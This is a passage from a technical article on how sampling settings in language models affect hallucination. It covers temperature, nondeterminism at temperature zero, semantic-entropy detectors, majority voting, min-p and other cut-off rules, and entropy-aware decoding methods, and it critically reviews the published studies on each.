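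Lower temperatures produced identical outputs more often, but Wang and colleagues found no clear relationship between temperature and accuracy. The more accurate models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, were also more stable. Setting the temperature to zero for such a task makes the results repeatable, which is useful for testing, but not necessarily better.

### Repeated questions and reworded questions

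Users rarely phrase a question the same way, so variation between prompts may matter as much as variation between draws from the same prompt. Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) compared the two kinds of variation in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, using 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu, such as whether a mother can pass the virus to a baby through breastfeeding. They took the questions from Reddit discussions and set the temperature to 1.

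Each model answered every original question 30 times and five reworded versions of it 30 times each, for 5,400 answers in all. The researchers measured cosine similarity and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, so unrelated texts would score about 0.5.

For the original questions, they averaged the similarity of every pair of answers. For the reworded ones, they first averaged the 30 vectors for each wording and then compared the five averages. GPT-5 scored higher for consistency across different wordings (0.962) than across repeats of the same wording (0.932), which would be odd if the two scores were directly comparable.

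Averaging explains the oddity, because it removes most of the random variation between answers. If $c$ is the average unscaled similarity between two answers and rewording has no effect at all, then two averages of $R$ answers have a similarity of about

$$\frac{c}{c+(1-c)/R}$$

A rescaled score of 0.932 corresponds to $c=0.864$. With $R=30$ the formula gives 0.995, or 0.997 after rescaling. GPT-5's 0.962 is well below that, so rewording did change its answers. The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for single answers to different wordings, assuming that answers to each reworded question vary as much as answers to the original:

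| Comparison | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Same wording, single answers | 0.932 | 0.968 |
| Different wordings, averaged answers | 0.962 | 0.966 |
| Different wordings, averaged answers, if rewording had no effect (estimate) | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Different wordings, single answers (estimate) | 0.90 | 0.94 |

On this estimate, rewording lowers the similarity by about 0.03 for both models, on top of the effect of sampling. Sampling lowers it by about the same amount for Gemini 3 Flash and by roughly twice as much for GPT-5. Dalla Pria and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may inflate the scores for reworded questions, but they still compare the two scores directly and report that GPT-5 is significantly more consistent across wordings than across repeats.

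The rewording also changed the questions more than a user's rephrasing would. One version told the model to start with a prior belief and update it, and another told it to compare the possible explanations. GPT-5's answers to the reworded questions averaged 2,580 tokens, compared with 1,586 for the originals, so some of the difference probably comes from length and style.

Scores above 0.9 show that the answers stayed on the same subject and had similar content. The answers could still contradict each other, since an essay concluding that breastfeeding can transmit the virus would share most of its content with one concluding that it can't. The study did not check whether the answers were correct.

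### Why answers can differ at temperature zero

Greedy decoding should always produce the same text from the same prompt, but in practice it often doesn't, because the token scores change slightly between requests.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In an example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

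Rounding would not cause variation if the numbers were always added in the same order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the changing order to the way a graphics processor schedules its parallel threads. Thinking Machines, an AI company, rejects that explanation because repeating the same multiplication on the same data always gives exactly the same result. It attributes the changing order to batching instead. A server processes several users' requests together, and the order in which its software adds numbers depends on how many requests are in the batch. That number depends on how busy the server is, which a user can't see or control.

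The company asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of the city. With software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, this software increased generation time from 26 seconds to 42.

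Rounding can only change the choice when the top two tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small Qwen model on the same texts alone and in batches of 32. The most probable token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%. At all 62, the top two scores had been within 0.05 of each other, so the first token was at most about 5% more probable than the second. Running a text alone more than once never changed anything, which supports the batching explanation.

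In the first section's example, Canberra's score is 2.7 higher than Sydney's, so rounding of this size could not change their order. It could change the order of two equally good ways to begin the sentence. The model would then continue from a different opening and may include different facts later.

The rate depends heavily on the set-up. In a comparable run, 320 positions changed with bfloat16, a common number format that keeps fewer digits, and none changed with 32-bit numbers. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found that, for one model, the differences disappeared when the texts were 512 tokens long. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B's greedy output for one prompt changed from the 58th token on in a batch of 8, but not in batches of 32 or 128. A developer who finds no variation in one configuration therefore can't assume there will be none in another.

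Small changes can have larger effects when a model reasons at length. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model varied with a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, or just under three of the test's 30 problems. The same model varied by about 1 point on a set of 500 problems. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation on AIME disappeared.

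Yuan and colleagues recommend either reporting several sampled runs with error bars or using 32-bit arithmetic for a single greedy run. These differences make experiments harder to reproduce, but none of the measurements shows that they make a model hallucinate more on average, because a near-tie between tokens can go either way.

### Disagreement as a warning

A model that makes up a birthday often gives a different date each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did when asked for Adam Kalai's. Disagreement between repeated answers can therefore be a sign of hallucination, and finding it doesn't require a source to check the answers against.

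Semantic entropy compares whole answers, while SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) checks individual sentences. It samples several more responses to the same prompt and estimates how well each one supports each sentence in the original response. If a biography gives a birthplace that only one of ten further samples supports, that sentence gets a high risk score. Sentence-level scores suit long answers better than a single score does, because a biography can be right about the person's career and wrong about their birthplace.

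Both methods depend on the model making different mistakes each time. Pawar and colleagues tested how often this holds, using GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B on seven datasets. They usually sampled ten answers per question at a temperature of 1. Among questions where the model hallucinated, all the answers fell into one cluster in 39% of cases for the ambiguous questions, rising to 99% for summaries of financial texts. Semantic entropy is zero in these cases, just as it is when all the answers agree and are right.

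Standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62 for GPT-5.4 on the scale that Snel and Oh used for token entropy, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Some of this failure probably comes from the clustering rather than the models. The financial summaries contained many similar names and figures, and two summaries that differ in one figure would easily pass a cosine threshold of 0.90. A variant that uses the exact similarities, without sorting answers into clusters, scored 0.75 on GPT-5.4's summaries, against 0.49 for the standard version, so the answers differed in ways that the clusters hid. But it scored only 0.47 on GPT-4.1-mini's summaries, so it isn't a general solution. Two-way entailment between single claims might do better, though Pawar and colleagues did not test it.

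Token probabilities can help when the answers agree. The researchers' TopK score adds the average entropy $H_i$ of the tokens in each answer to the variance, across answers, of the average log-probability $\bar\ell_i$:

$$U=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}H_i+\operatorname{Var}(\bar\ell_i)$$

When all the answers fell into one cluster, this score was typically higher for hallucinations than for correct answers on six of the seven datasets. But between 21% and 56% of these hallucinations, depending on the dataset, scored below the median correct answer. In those cases the model repeated a false claim and assigned high probabilities to its tokens.

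Classifiers trained on both kinds of signal scored best or tied for best in 11 of 26 combinations of model and dataset, but they need labelled examples of hallucinations from the same kind of task. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.5 to 1.2 to provoke more disagreement increased their average score from 0.63 to 0.71 on HotpotQA, but reduced it from 0.70 to 0.46 on the ambiguous questions, where disagreement often reflects several correct answers.

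### Majority voting

Repeated answers can also improve the final answer. In self-consistency, a method from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), the model samples several chains of reasoning for the same problem, and a program returns the most common final answer. Several lines of reasoning can often lead to the correct result, while mistakes tend to lead to different results.

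With only two possible answers and independent samples, the effect is easy to calculate:

| Chance that one answer is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 15 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 21% |
| 60% | 68% | 79% |
| 80% | 94% | over 99% |

Voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to be the final one, which improves results on questions where that answer is correct and worsens them on questions where it is wrong.

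Voting over many samples can beat greedy decoding when the correct answer has the highest total probability but that probability is split between several wordings or lines of reasoning, as in the previous section's example of three wordings. For free text, the program has to count meanings instead of exact strings, as ranking dialogue replies by agreement also does. If the answer is a single token, a vote over many samples picks the most probable token, which greedy decoding finds in one attempt.

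For multiple-choice questions, Pinhanez and colleagues recorded how often the correct letter was the most common of ten answers, counting ties as correct. At a temperature of 1, this form of voting raised the score of Llama 3 8B without post-training from 42.8% for an average single answer to 57%. But a single answer at a temperature of 0.3 scored 59.0%, so voting only recovered accuracy lost at the higher temperature. After post-training, the same model gained about 2 points from voting, and Llama 3.3 70B gained nothing. The models chose a letter without reasoning first, so these results provide little evidence about how voting affects long solutions.

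At a temperature of 1, Llama 3.3 70B gave the same wrong letter in at least nine of its ten answers on 16% of the questions. These made up about four fifths of the questions it got wrong. A vote returns the wrong letter on all of them, and a nine-to-one split has a semantic entropy of only 0.33 nats, so a detector that flags high entropy would probably miss most of these errors.

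## Do newer cut-off rules such as min-p keep harmful tokens out?

Newer cut-off rules exclude incoherent tokens better than top-p does at high temperatures. At the temperatures most systems use by default, roughly 0.6 to 1, they make little measurable difference to accuracy. None of them reliably removes a wrong name whose probability is nearly as high as the right one's.

### How the newer rules choose

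In the table, $P_{\max}$ is the top token's probability, $z_{\max}$ is its score, $H$ is the entropy of the distribution, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores across the vocabulary.

| Rule | Keeps a token $v$ if |
|---|---|
| Epsilon-sampling | $P(v)\ge\epsilon$ |
| Eta-sampling | $P(v)\ge\min\{\epsilon,\ \sqrt{\epsilon}\,e^{-H}\}$ |
| Min-p | $P(v)\ge b\,P_{\max}$ |
| Top-nσ | $z_v\ge z_{\max}-n\sigma$ |
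| P-less | $P(v)\ge\sum_u P(u)^2$ |

Epsilon-sampling drops tokens whose probability is below a fixed threshold. Eta-sampling lowers that threshold when there are many good options. With $\epsilon=0.0009$, this happens when more than about 33 tokens are equally likely. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p, which keeps tokens that are at least a fraction $b$ as likely as the top one, and recommends setting $b$ between 0.05 and 0.1. Top-nσ makes a similar comparison using scores instead of probabilities. P-less has nothing to tune, because its threshold is the chance that two independent draws would pick the same token.

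Min-k, from Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, sorts the scores from highest to lowest and looks for a sharp drop:

$$k=\arg\max_i\ \frac{z_{(i)}-z_{(i+1)}}{i\,(z_{\max}-z_{\min})}$$

It then keeps the top $k$ tokens. Dividing by $i$ favours drops near the top of the list, and a fallback rule keeps more tokens if all the scores are almost equal.

The next table applies these rules to the two examples from the first section, the capital of Australia (0.90, 0.06 and 0.04) and the story opening, which has twenty equally likely next tokens. The middle column shows the Australia example after a temperature of 2 has changed its probabilities to 0.68, 0.18 and 0.14.

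| Rule | Capital, T = 1 | Capital, T = 2 | Story opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | Canberra, Sydney | All three | 19 of 20 |
| Epsilon or eta, ε = 0.0009 | All three | All three | All 20 |
| Min-p, b = 0.05 | Canberra, Sydney | All three | All 20 |
| Min-p, b = 0.1 | Canberra | All three | All 20 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | Canberra | Canberra | All 20 |
| P-less | Canberra | Canberra | All 20 |
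| Min-k | Canberra | Canberra | All 20 |

At a temperature of 1, min-p at 0.1 works as its designers intended, allowing few tokens for the capital and many for the story. Epsilon- and eta-sampling remove only extremely unlikely tokens, so they keep both wrong cities.

Min-k can be stricter than it appears in the story column. For example, if the top token's score is 0.3 above the next nineteen, which are tied, and the scores then fall by 5, min-k counts the first drop as 0.3 and the second as 5/20 = 0.25. It therefore keeps only the top token, although that token is just 35% more probable than each of the next nineteen. This is cautious when only one answer is right, but at the start of a story it removes nineteen good options.

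The rules help much less when the model hasn't learned the fact. Min-p at 0.1 keeps any wrong name that is at least a tenth as probable as the top token. For the obscure painter in the second section, it removes the thousand unlikely towns but keeps the twenty leading ones, nineteen of which are wrong. The chance of a false birthplace is still 95%, about the same as with top-p.

### Temperature before or after the cut-off

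If temperature comes first, it changes the probabilities that top-p and min-p use. For min-p, the effect follows from the softmax formula. The ratio of a token's probability to the top token's is $e^{(z_v-z_{\max})/T}$, so min-p keeps every token for which

$$z_{\max}-z_v\le T\ln(1/b)$$

With $b=0.1$, min-p keeps tokens whose scores are up to 2.3 below the top score at a temperature of 1, and up to 4.6 below at a temperature of 2. Sydney's score is 2.7 below Canberra's, so min-p keeps it only at the higher temperature.

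Top-p usually does worse with a full vocabulary, because it has to keep adding tokens until their combined probability reaches its threshold. Nguyen and colleagues show this with a sentence in which the model has to name what is refracted, reflected and dispersed to form a rainbow. The model gave "light" a probability of 98.3% at temperature 1 and 34.4% at temperature 3. At temperature 3, top-p still allowed "water", "a" and "moisture", while min-p kept only "light" and "sunlight", with rescaled probabilities of 80.9% and 19.1%.

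The result reads better than top-p's, but "sunlight" had a probability of only 1.3% at a temperature of 1. If this second token had been a wrong name instead of a near-synonym, the chance of an error would have risen from 1.3% to about 20%, even with min-p.

Top-nσ keeps the same tokens at every temperature, because temperature scales the gaps between token scores and the scores' standard deviation by the same factor. Ding and colleagues prove that the position of the drop that min-k looks for also doesn't depend on temperature. The tokens that p-less keeps can change with temperature. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 at a temperature of 1, p-less keeps two of them, but at 0.5 it keeps only one.

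Developers can get the same stability from any rule by applying the cut-off before the temperature. This is the default order in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running open models. Min-p at 0.1 would then keep only Canberra at every temperature. In either order, a high temperature would still even out the probabilities of the remaining tokens, so a plausible wrong name that passed the cut-off would become more likely.

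### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues tested min-p mainly on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 models. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

| Temperature | No cut-off | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Min-p, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| 0.7 | 74.0% | 75.7% | 75.4% |
| 1 | 64.6% | 73.3% | 73.0% |
| 1.5 | 3.1% | 28.8% | 75.4% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 52.1% |
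| 3 | 0% | 0% | 2.5% |

Min-p was far better at a temperature of 1.5 and no better than top-p at 1 or below. It never beat greedy decoding here.

On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, Mistral 7B at a temperature of 2 scored 26.3% with min-p and 6.5% with top-p. Random guessing would score 25%, so min-p kept the model coherent enough to pick an option, but there is little evidence that the model picked the right one more often than chance.

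The paper, which the ICLR 2025 conference selected for an oral presentation, also reported that people preferred stories written with min-p. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalysed the data and found that the original paper had left out the human ratings for sampling with no cut-off, a third of the total. They compared min-p with top-p or no cut-off in twelve tests, using the settings meant to produce varied stories. Min-p was significantly better in five tests, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests.

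Nguyen and colleagues pooled all the ratings into a single test, including those for top-p at 0.1. That setting is close to greedy decoding, so the three stories each participant compared would have been very similar, and participants rated their diversity at about 2 out of 10. Including these ratings made top-p look much worse than it is at normal settings.

Schaeffer and colleagues also ran a test on GSM8K, which took about 6,000 A100 hours including a rerun. They tested base and post-trained versions of nine models, 18 in all, at 31 temperatures, with six settings each for top-k, top-p and min-p. Trying more settings gives a rule more chances of a lucky high score, so they drew equal numbers of settings for each rule and compared the best results. According to the lead author's blog post, *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, 2025), the choice of rule made little difference for 15 of the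 18 models, and top-p did better for the other three. In the rerun, which used a different prompt format, min-p did better for two Gemma 2 models.

In response, Nguyen and colleagues added the missing ratings and a second human study to their paper, and withdrew a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p. They still conclude that min-p is better, and defend comparing rules at fixed temperatures, arguing that users typically choose a temperature and keep it. Schaeffer and colleagues interpret the second study differently, noting that min-p was ahead in some high-temperature conditions, but its stories there scored lower than its own stories at lower temperatures.

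Much of the disagreement is about whether to compare min-p and top-p at a fixed high temperature or with the temperature chosen freely. The evidence favours min-p at a temperature of 2, but factual work rarely needs a temperature that high. When users can choose any temperature, there is little reason to expect min-p to score higher.

### Some models collapse at high temperatures

In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) tested whether cut-off rules help at ordinary temperatures. The study covered thirteen open post-trained models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. La Rosa also ran ten of the models with top-k, top-p, min-p and top-nσ.

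Six of the models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3 with no cut-off. The other seven lost at most 10. Post-training made a large difference, since Llama 3.1 8B lost 38 points and Hermes 3, which another group trained from the same base model, lost 19.

The six fragile models mostly failed by not answering. The share of responses that hit the length limit or contained no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share that stated a wrong answer stayed level or fell. Among the responses that finished, three models were about as accurate as under greedy decoding and three were less accurate. So the higher temperature may have caused some additional wrong answers, but most of the drop in accuracy came from gibberish.

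| Models | Temperature | Largest gain from a cut-off rule |
|---|---|---|
| Six stable models | 0.7 and 1 | 3.3 points |
| Six stable models | 1.3 | 9.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 and 1 | 11.2 points |
| Three other fragile models | 1.3 | 21.3 points |

The 3.3-point gain is the best of 96 comparisons, most of which were within 3 points of zero, so it is probably due to chance. Llama 3.1 8B benefited at a temperature of 1 because its accuracy had already started to fall there. At 1.3, the best rule for each fragile model and test brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7. La Rosa also tested three models at temperatures up to 2. Top-p delayed the collapse in half the cases, min-p delayed it further, and top-nσ prevented it.

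Applying the cut-off before the temperature, rather than after it, changed accuracy by at most 4 points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1. The order matters in principle but makes little difference at ordinary temperatures.

Each test used only 50 questions, and the MMLU-Pro questions were all about business. The statistical upper limit on the largest gain for the stable models was 9 points, so the study doesn't rule out modest benefits. The models' reasoning modes were also switched off, and the tests didn't include long, open-ended writing, which cut-off rules were designed for.

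A developer can check whether a model is fragile at high temperatures without knowing the correct answers. They can run the same prompts at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.3 and count how many responses hit the length limit or lack an answer. If those counts are much higher at 1.3, either a lower temperature or a cut-off rule should recover most of the lost performance.

### Nested sets of tokens

Comparisons between cut-off rules are also hard to interpret because most of the rules differ only in where they stop. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, point out that nearly all of them sort the tokens by probability and keep the top of the list. At any given step, the set that one rule keeps therefore contains the set that the other keeps. (A few rules, such as locally typical sampling, use a different order and can even drop the top token.)

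Suppose that the stricter rule keeps tokens with a total probability of $Z_A$ and the looser one keeps $Z_B$. A draw from the looser rule then falls outside the stricter rule's set with probability

$$1-\frac{Z_A}{Z_B}$$

Khanbayov and Kurban run min-p and top-p on the same random draws, so the two write identical text until a draw lands on a token that only one of them allows. In the example about the capital of Australia, min-p at 0.1 keeps tokens with a total probability of 0.90, and top-p at 0.95 keeps 0.96. Top-p therefore has a 6.25% chance (0.06 / 0.96) of picking a token that min-p excludes. Even a small chance at each step adds up over a long text.

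A test of min-p at 0.1 against top-p at 0.99 is weak evidence about which rule is better. Min-p may score better just because that setting discards more of the tail, and a stricter top-p might have done equally well. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing settings that keep the same total probability on average, but Khanbayov and Kurban found that rules matched in this way still produced different texts most of the time. Each rule was stricter than the other at some steps and looser at others. A matched comparison is still more informative, because the remaining difference is where each rule is strict.

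They tested the theory on open models from 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, using mathematics and science questions at a temperature of 1. With Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, texts generated with min-p at 0.05 and top-p at 0.95 diverged within 256 tokens in 73% of 200 pairs, and within 1,024 tokens in 93.5%. The formula predicted 72.2% and 94.5%.

The different texts mostly led to the same answers. Across eight pairs of settings on this model, the largest difference in accuracy was under 2.4 percentage points. In one example, the wording of the min-p and top-p solutions diverged at the ninth token, but both reached the correct answer, 160.

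Differences this small are very hard to measure. Detecting a one-point difference with one answer per problem would take about 15,000 to 24,000 problems if both rules answer the same problems with separate random draws, and GSM8K's test set has only 1,319. Using the same random draws for both rules reduced the variance by a factor of 1.3 to 3.8 in the more reliable comparisons. With shared draws and eight answers per problem, GSM8K would be large enough. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, would need about 210 answers per problem, and possibly no number would be enough.

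Most published comparisons are much smaller, so they can show that one rule prevents a collapse but can't reliably rank rules that differ by a point or two. The same would be true of hallucination rates. If a new rule removed one false answer in a hundred, a 50-question test would almost certainly fail to detect the difference.

### What accuracy tests miss

All of these benchmarks score final answers, so a solution can contain a false statement and still be marked correct if it ends with the right number. "I don't know" counts as an error, although it isn't a hallucination. The questions also give a model few opportunities to invent a name or a reference, because word problems supply the facts and multiple-choice questions supply the possible answers.

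Some of the findings probably apply to factual writing too. A model that writes gibberish at a temperature of 1.5 will not write accurate biographies, so a rule that prevents the gibberish should help. The lack of a clear gain at temperatures of 0.7 and 1 suggests that stray tokens rarely change a stable model's final answer. They might still change a date in a long report, and these scores would not reflect one wrong date among hundreds of correct details.

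In several of the older summarisation and dialogue tests, stricter top-p settings reduced unsupported content. This is only indirect evidence for min-p, but a strict min-p setting would probably have the same effect. The benefit would come from the strictness, which top-p or a lower temperature can also provide.

In *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI*, Fingscheidt, Blumenberg and Möller (2026) give an example that does involve a false fact. They asked a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model which river flows through the German city of Braunschweig (the Oker), at a temperature of 0.8 with top-k and top-p also active. With min-p off, the model misspelled the name as "Ocker". With min-p at 0.06 it named the Oste, and at 0.15 the Oder, both real rivers elsewhere in Germany. At 0.15 it also added that the Oder does not flow through Braunschweig.

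Fingscheidt and colleagues take that correction as a sign that stricter sampling makes a model more truthful. One response at each setting is too little evidence for this, and the model never gave the right name. The stricter settings also replaced a recognisable misspelling with the names of real rivers, which a reader is less likely to question.

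## Can randomness be reduced only where facts are at stake?

So far, randomness can be only roughly confined to choices where no facts are at stake. A model's next-token probabilities don't show whether a choice is a matter of fact or of style, so rules that use only these probabilities often leave randomness in factual choices. Methods that add another signal, such as a comparison with other models, have done better in tests, but either the gains in factual accuracy were small or the researchers measured something other than factual accuracy.

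### Two reasons for a flat distribution

A model can be uncertain because many continuations are acceptable or because it hasn't learned which one is true. Suppose that after "The weather was", a model gives "cold" a probability of 0.40 and "warm", "wet", "grey" and "fine" 0.15 each. After "She was born in", it gives Lyon, the correct answer, 0.40 and four other cities 0.15 each.

Both distributions have an entropy of about 1.5 nats. Top-p, min-p and every other rule that uses only the probabilities must treat them identically. Unrestricted sampling varies the weather but gets the birthplace wrong 60% of the time, while greedy decoding gets the birthplace right but makes the weather cold in every story. Semantic entropy doesn't separate the two cases either, because "cold" and "warm" differ in meaning just as two cities do.

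Even a perfect detector of factual choices would help only where the model's best guess is right, as with Lyon.

### Switching on the model's confidence

The simplest signal is the entropy $H$ itself. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, proposed greedy-nucleus sampling, which takes the top token when the entropy is at or below a threshold $\eta$ and uses top-p otherwise:

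$$w_t=\begin{cases}\arg\max_v P(v) & \text{if } H\le\eta\\[2pt] \text{a draw from the top-}p\text{ set} & \text{if } H>\eta\end{cases}$$

With $\eta=1$, this rule always selects Canberra in the first section's example, where the entropy is 0.39. It samples after both "The weather was" and "She was born in". The rule takes almost no compute and prevents unlucky draws where the model is confident, but the birthplace stays as random as before.

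Top-p already does much of this. At $p=0.5$, it takes the top token whenever that token has at least half the probability. If the top token has less than half, the entropy is above $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. So with $p=0.5$ and any $\eta$ below 0.69, greedy-nucleus sampling is the same as ordinary top-p.

Li and colleagues compared decoding methods on 1,000 questions, about 200 in each of five subjects. GPT-4 extracted the factual statements from each response and judged whether they were true. Its judgements matched human labels 92% to 95% of the time. The table shows the share of Llama 2-Chat 7B's responses that contained at least one false statement.

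| Method | Biomedicine | Finance | Science | Education | Open domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 69.1% | 69.4% | 49.3% | 71.5% | 77.4% |
| Top-p, p = 0.5 | 79.7% | 63.4% | 50.2% | 61.5% | 74.9% |
| Top-k, k = 20 | 76.3% | 59.4% | 50.2% | 64.0% | 72.3% |
| Beam search, width 5 | 73.1% | 59.5% | 47.0% | 63.4% | 73.8% |
| Greedy-nucleus | 69.5% | 72.6% | 47.5% | 73.3% | 83.1% |
| Factual-nucleus | 75.0% | 70.7% | 41.0% | 68.4% | 76.7% |

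(Elsewhere the paper gives 49.2% for top-p on science.) The rates are much higher than in ordinary use because the researchers chose questions on which ChatGPT's answers varied a lot.

Li and colleagues conclude that sampling causes more hallucination in professional subjects, such as science, and greedy decoding causes more in open-ended ones, such as education. The evidence is weak. With 200 questions per subject, only two of the gaps between greedy decoding and top-p are larger than chance would usually produce (10.6 points in biomedicine and 10.1 in education). The gap in science is about one point. ChatGPT's hallucination rates in biomedicine were almost equal, at 48.8% with greedy decoding and 49.5% with top-p.

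They also describe greedy-nucleus sampling as comparable to or better than the standard methods in biomedicine and science. In the other three subjects it had the highest rate in the table, and its average over all five, 69.2%, was also the highest. Its results mostly resemble those of greedy decoding, which suggests that the threshold was high enough to make most choices greedy. Giving the model two web search results had a much larger effect than any decoding method, lowering the average from 67.3% to 52.5%.

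Zhang, Bao and Huang (2024), in *EDT*, adjust the temperature smoothly instead of switching:

$$T=T_0\times 0.8^{\,\theta/H}$$

Here $T_0$ is the highest temperature allowed, and $\theta$ controls how strongly confidence lowers it. With their suggested starting values of $T_0=0.6$ and $\theta=0.1$, an entropy of 0.05 gives a temperature of 0.38. The Canberra example gets 0.57, and the weather and birthplace examples both get 0.59. They reason that sampling should explore more answers when the model is uncertain. This suits someone who wants several different summaries, but it is a poor policy for a birthplace. Their tests measured word overlap with reference texts and variety between outputs, so they don't show how the method affects factual accuracy.

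Reversing the rule, so that randomness falls as entropy rises, protects facts such as a birthplace but makes open-ended text, such as a description of the weather, repetitive. Chang and colleagues tried this by lowering the top-p threshold wherever the model's entropy was high, and it worked much worse than the method they proposed.

### How uncertain would a better model be?

That method, REAL sampling, compares the model's uncertainty with the uncertainty an ideal model would still have. Larger models are usually more certain than smaller ones, but the difference depends on the context. A larger model is more likely to know where someone was born, so its entropy after "She was born in" should be lower, whereas more knowledge can't settle which word should follow "The weather was".

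The researchers measured the entropies of seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on text from Wikipedia and the web. They then trained a separate 70-million-parameter model to predict, from the last 40 tokens of context, how the entropy falls as model size grows. Extending that curve to an infinitely large model gives an estimate $z$ of the uncertainty that no model could remove. If $e$ is the predicted entropy of the model that writes the text, the top-p threshold is

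$$p=\exp\left(-\frac{e-z}{\tau}\right)$$

where a higher $\tau$ allows more randomness overall. Suppose that $e$ is 1.5 in both examples, while $z$ is 1.4 for the weather and 0.2 for the birthplace. With $\tau=1$, the thresholds are 0.90 and 0.27. Top-p then keeps all five words for the weather but only Lyon for the birthplace.

Using a small model to make the prediction avoids running all seven at every step. It also smooths out noise, because a small model gives similar predictions for similar contexts. It can learn that films usually have few writers, though not how many people wrote a particular film.

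Chang and colleagues prove that, with $\tau=1$, the threshold never exceeds the total probability of the correct continuations. The proof assumes that the estimate of $e-z$ is exact and that the model's top tokens are all correct, in the right proportions, so it doesn't cover cases where the model gives a wrong token a high probability. The bound also loosens as $\tau$ rises. In the birthplace example, Lyon's probability is 0.40, but with $\tau=2$ the bound is $\sqrt{0.40}$, or 0.63, which is high enough for a wrong city to be sampled.

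Human evaluators compared the method at $\tau=2$ with top-p. They judged text that Pythia 6.9B generated by continuing the Wikipedia-based prompts Lee and colleagues had used to test factual-nucleus sampling.

| Measure | Top-p, p = 0.6 | REAL, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity error | 40.2% | 38.9% |
| Sentences that Wikipedia supports | 7.9% | 9.4% |
| Distinct two-token sequences | 27.5% | 26.6% |
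| Texts ending in repetition | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Human rating of factuality, 1 to 5 | 2.15 | 2.32 |

The improvements are small but probably real, since the automatic scores cover 28,000 continuations. REAL sampling also produced slightly less varied text, and a slightly stricter top-p might have closed part of the gap in factuality. Two raters compared the continuations of each of 100 prompts. They rated REAL sampling more factual in 26% of comparisons and less factual in 20.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. They preferred its overall quality more clearly, by 29.5% to 17%.

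Removing $z$ from the formula made the results worse, particularly at low diversity, so the estimate of the ideal model's uncertainty helps. But even without $z$, the small model's smoothed prediction of entropy worked much better than the writing model's actual entropy. Chang and colleagues suggest that the decoder should sample less randomly wherever the next token is generally hard to predict, such as at the start of a name, whether or not the writing model is uncertain there. If so, the method works partly by identifying these kinds of position, which factual-nucleus sampling does more crudely by counting tokens.

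The extra model increased generation time by 11% in a version not optimised for speed. A developer also needs a family of at least three models of different sizes trained on the same data, or a predictor borrowed from another family. The predictor trained on Pythia improved results for two other models, OPT and OpenLLaMA.

The method can mistake missing knowledge for a free choice when larger models haven't learned the fact either. For example, if all seven models are equally unsure where an obscure painter was born, the entropy curve is flat. The small model may avoid this mistake if it happens to treat the painter like other people with known birthplaces. The models in the tests also had no post-training, which concentrates probability even on wrong answers, so entropy may be a worse guide to missing knowledge in a chat model.

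### Learning where a random choice is risky

Another approach is to find out by experiment where a random choice leads to a wrong answer. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, define the sampling risk after a partial text $x$ as

$$\text{risk}(x)=R(x)-\mathbb{E}_{v\sim P}\big[R([x,v])\big]$$

$R(x)$ is 1 if greedy decoding from that point reaches the correct final answer, and 0 otherwise. The second term is the average result of sampling the next token $v$ and then finishing the text greedily.

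In one of their examples, a school word problem, the solution has reached "So the cleats cost". Greedy decoding continues with 20 and reaches the correct total of 115. Continuing with 30 instead leads to "30 - 20 = 10" and a total of 105. Suppose that 20 has a probability of 0.7, 30 has 0.2, and a different wording that leads to the correct total has 0.1. Sampling then succeeds 80% of the time, so the risk is 0.2. The different wording adds to the entropy without adding to the risk.

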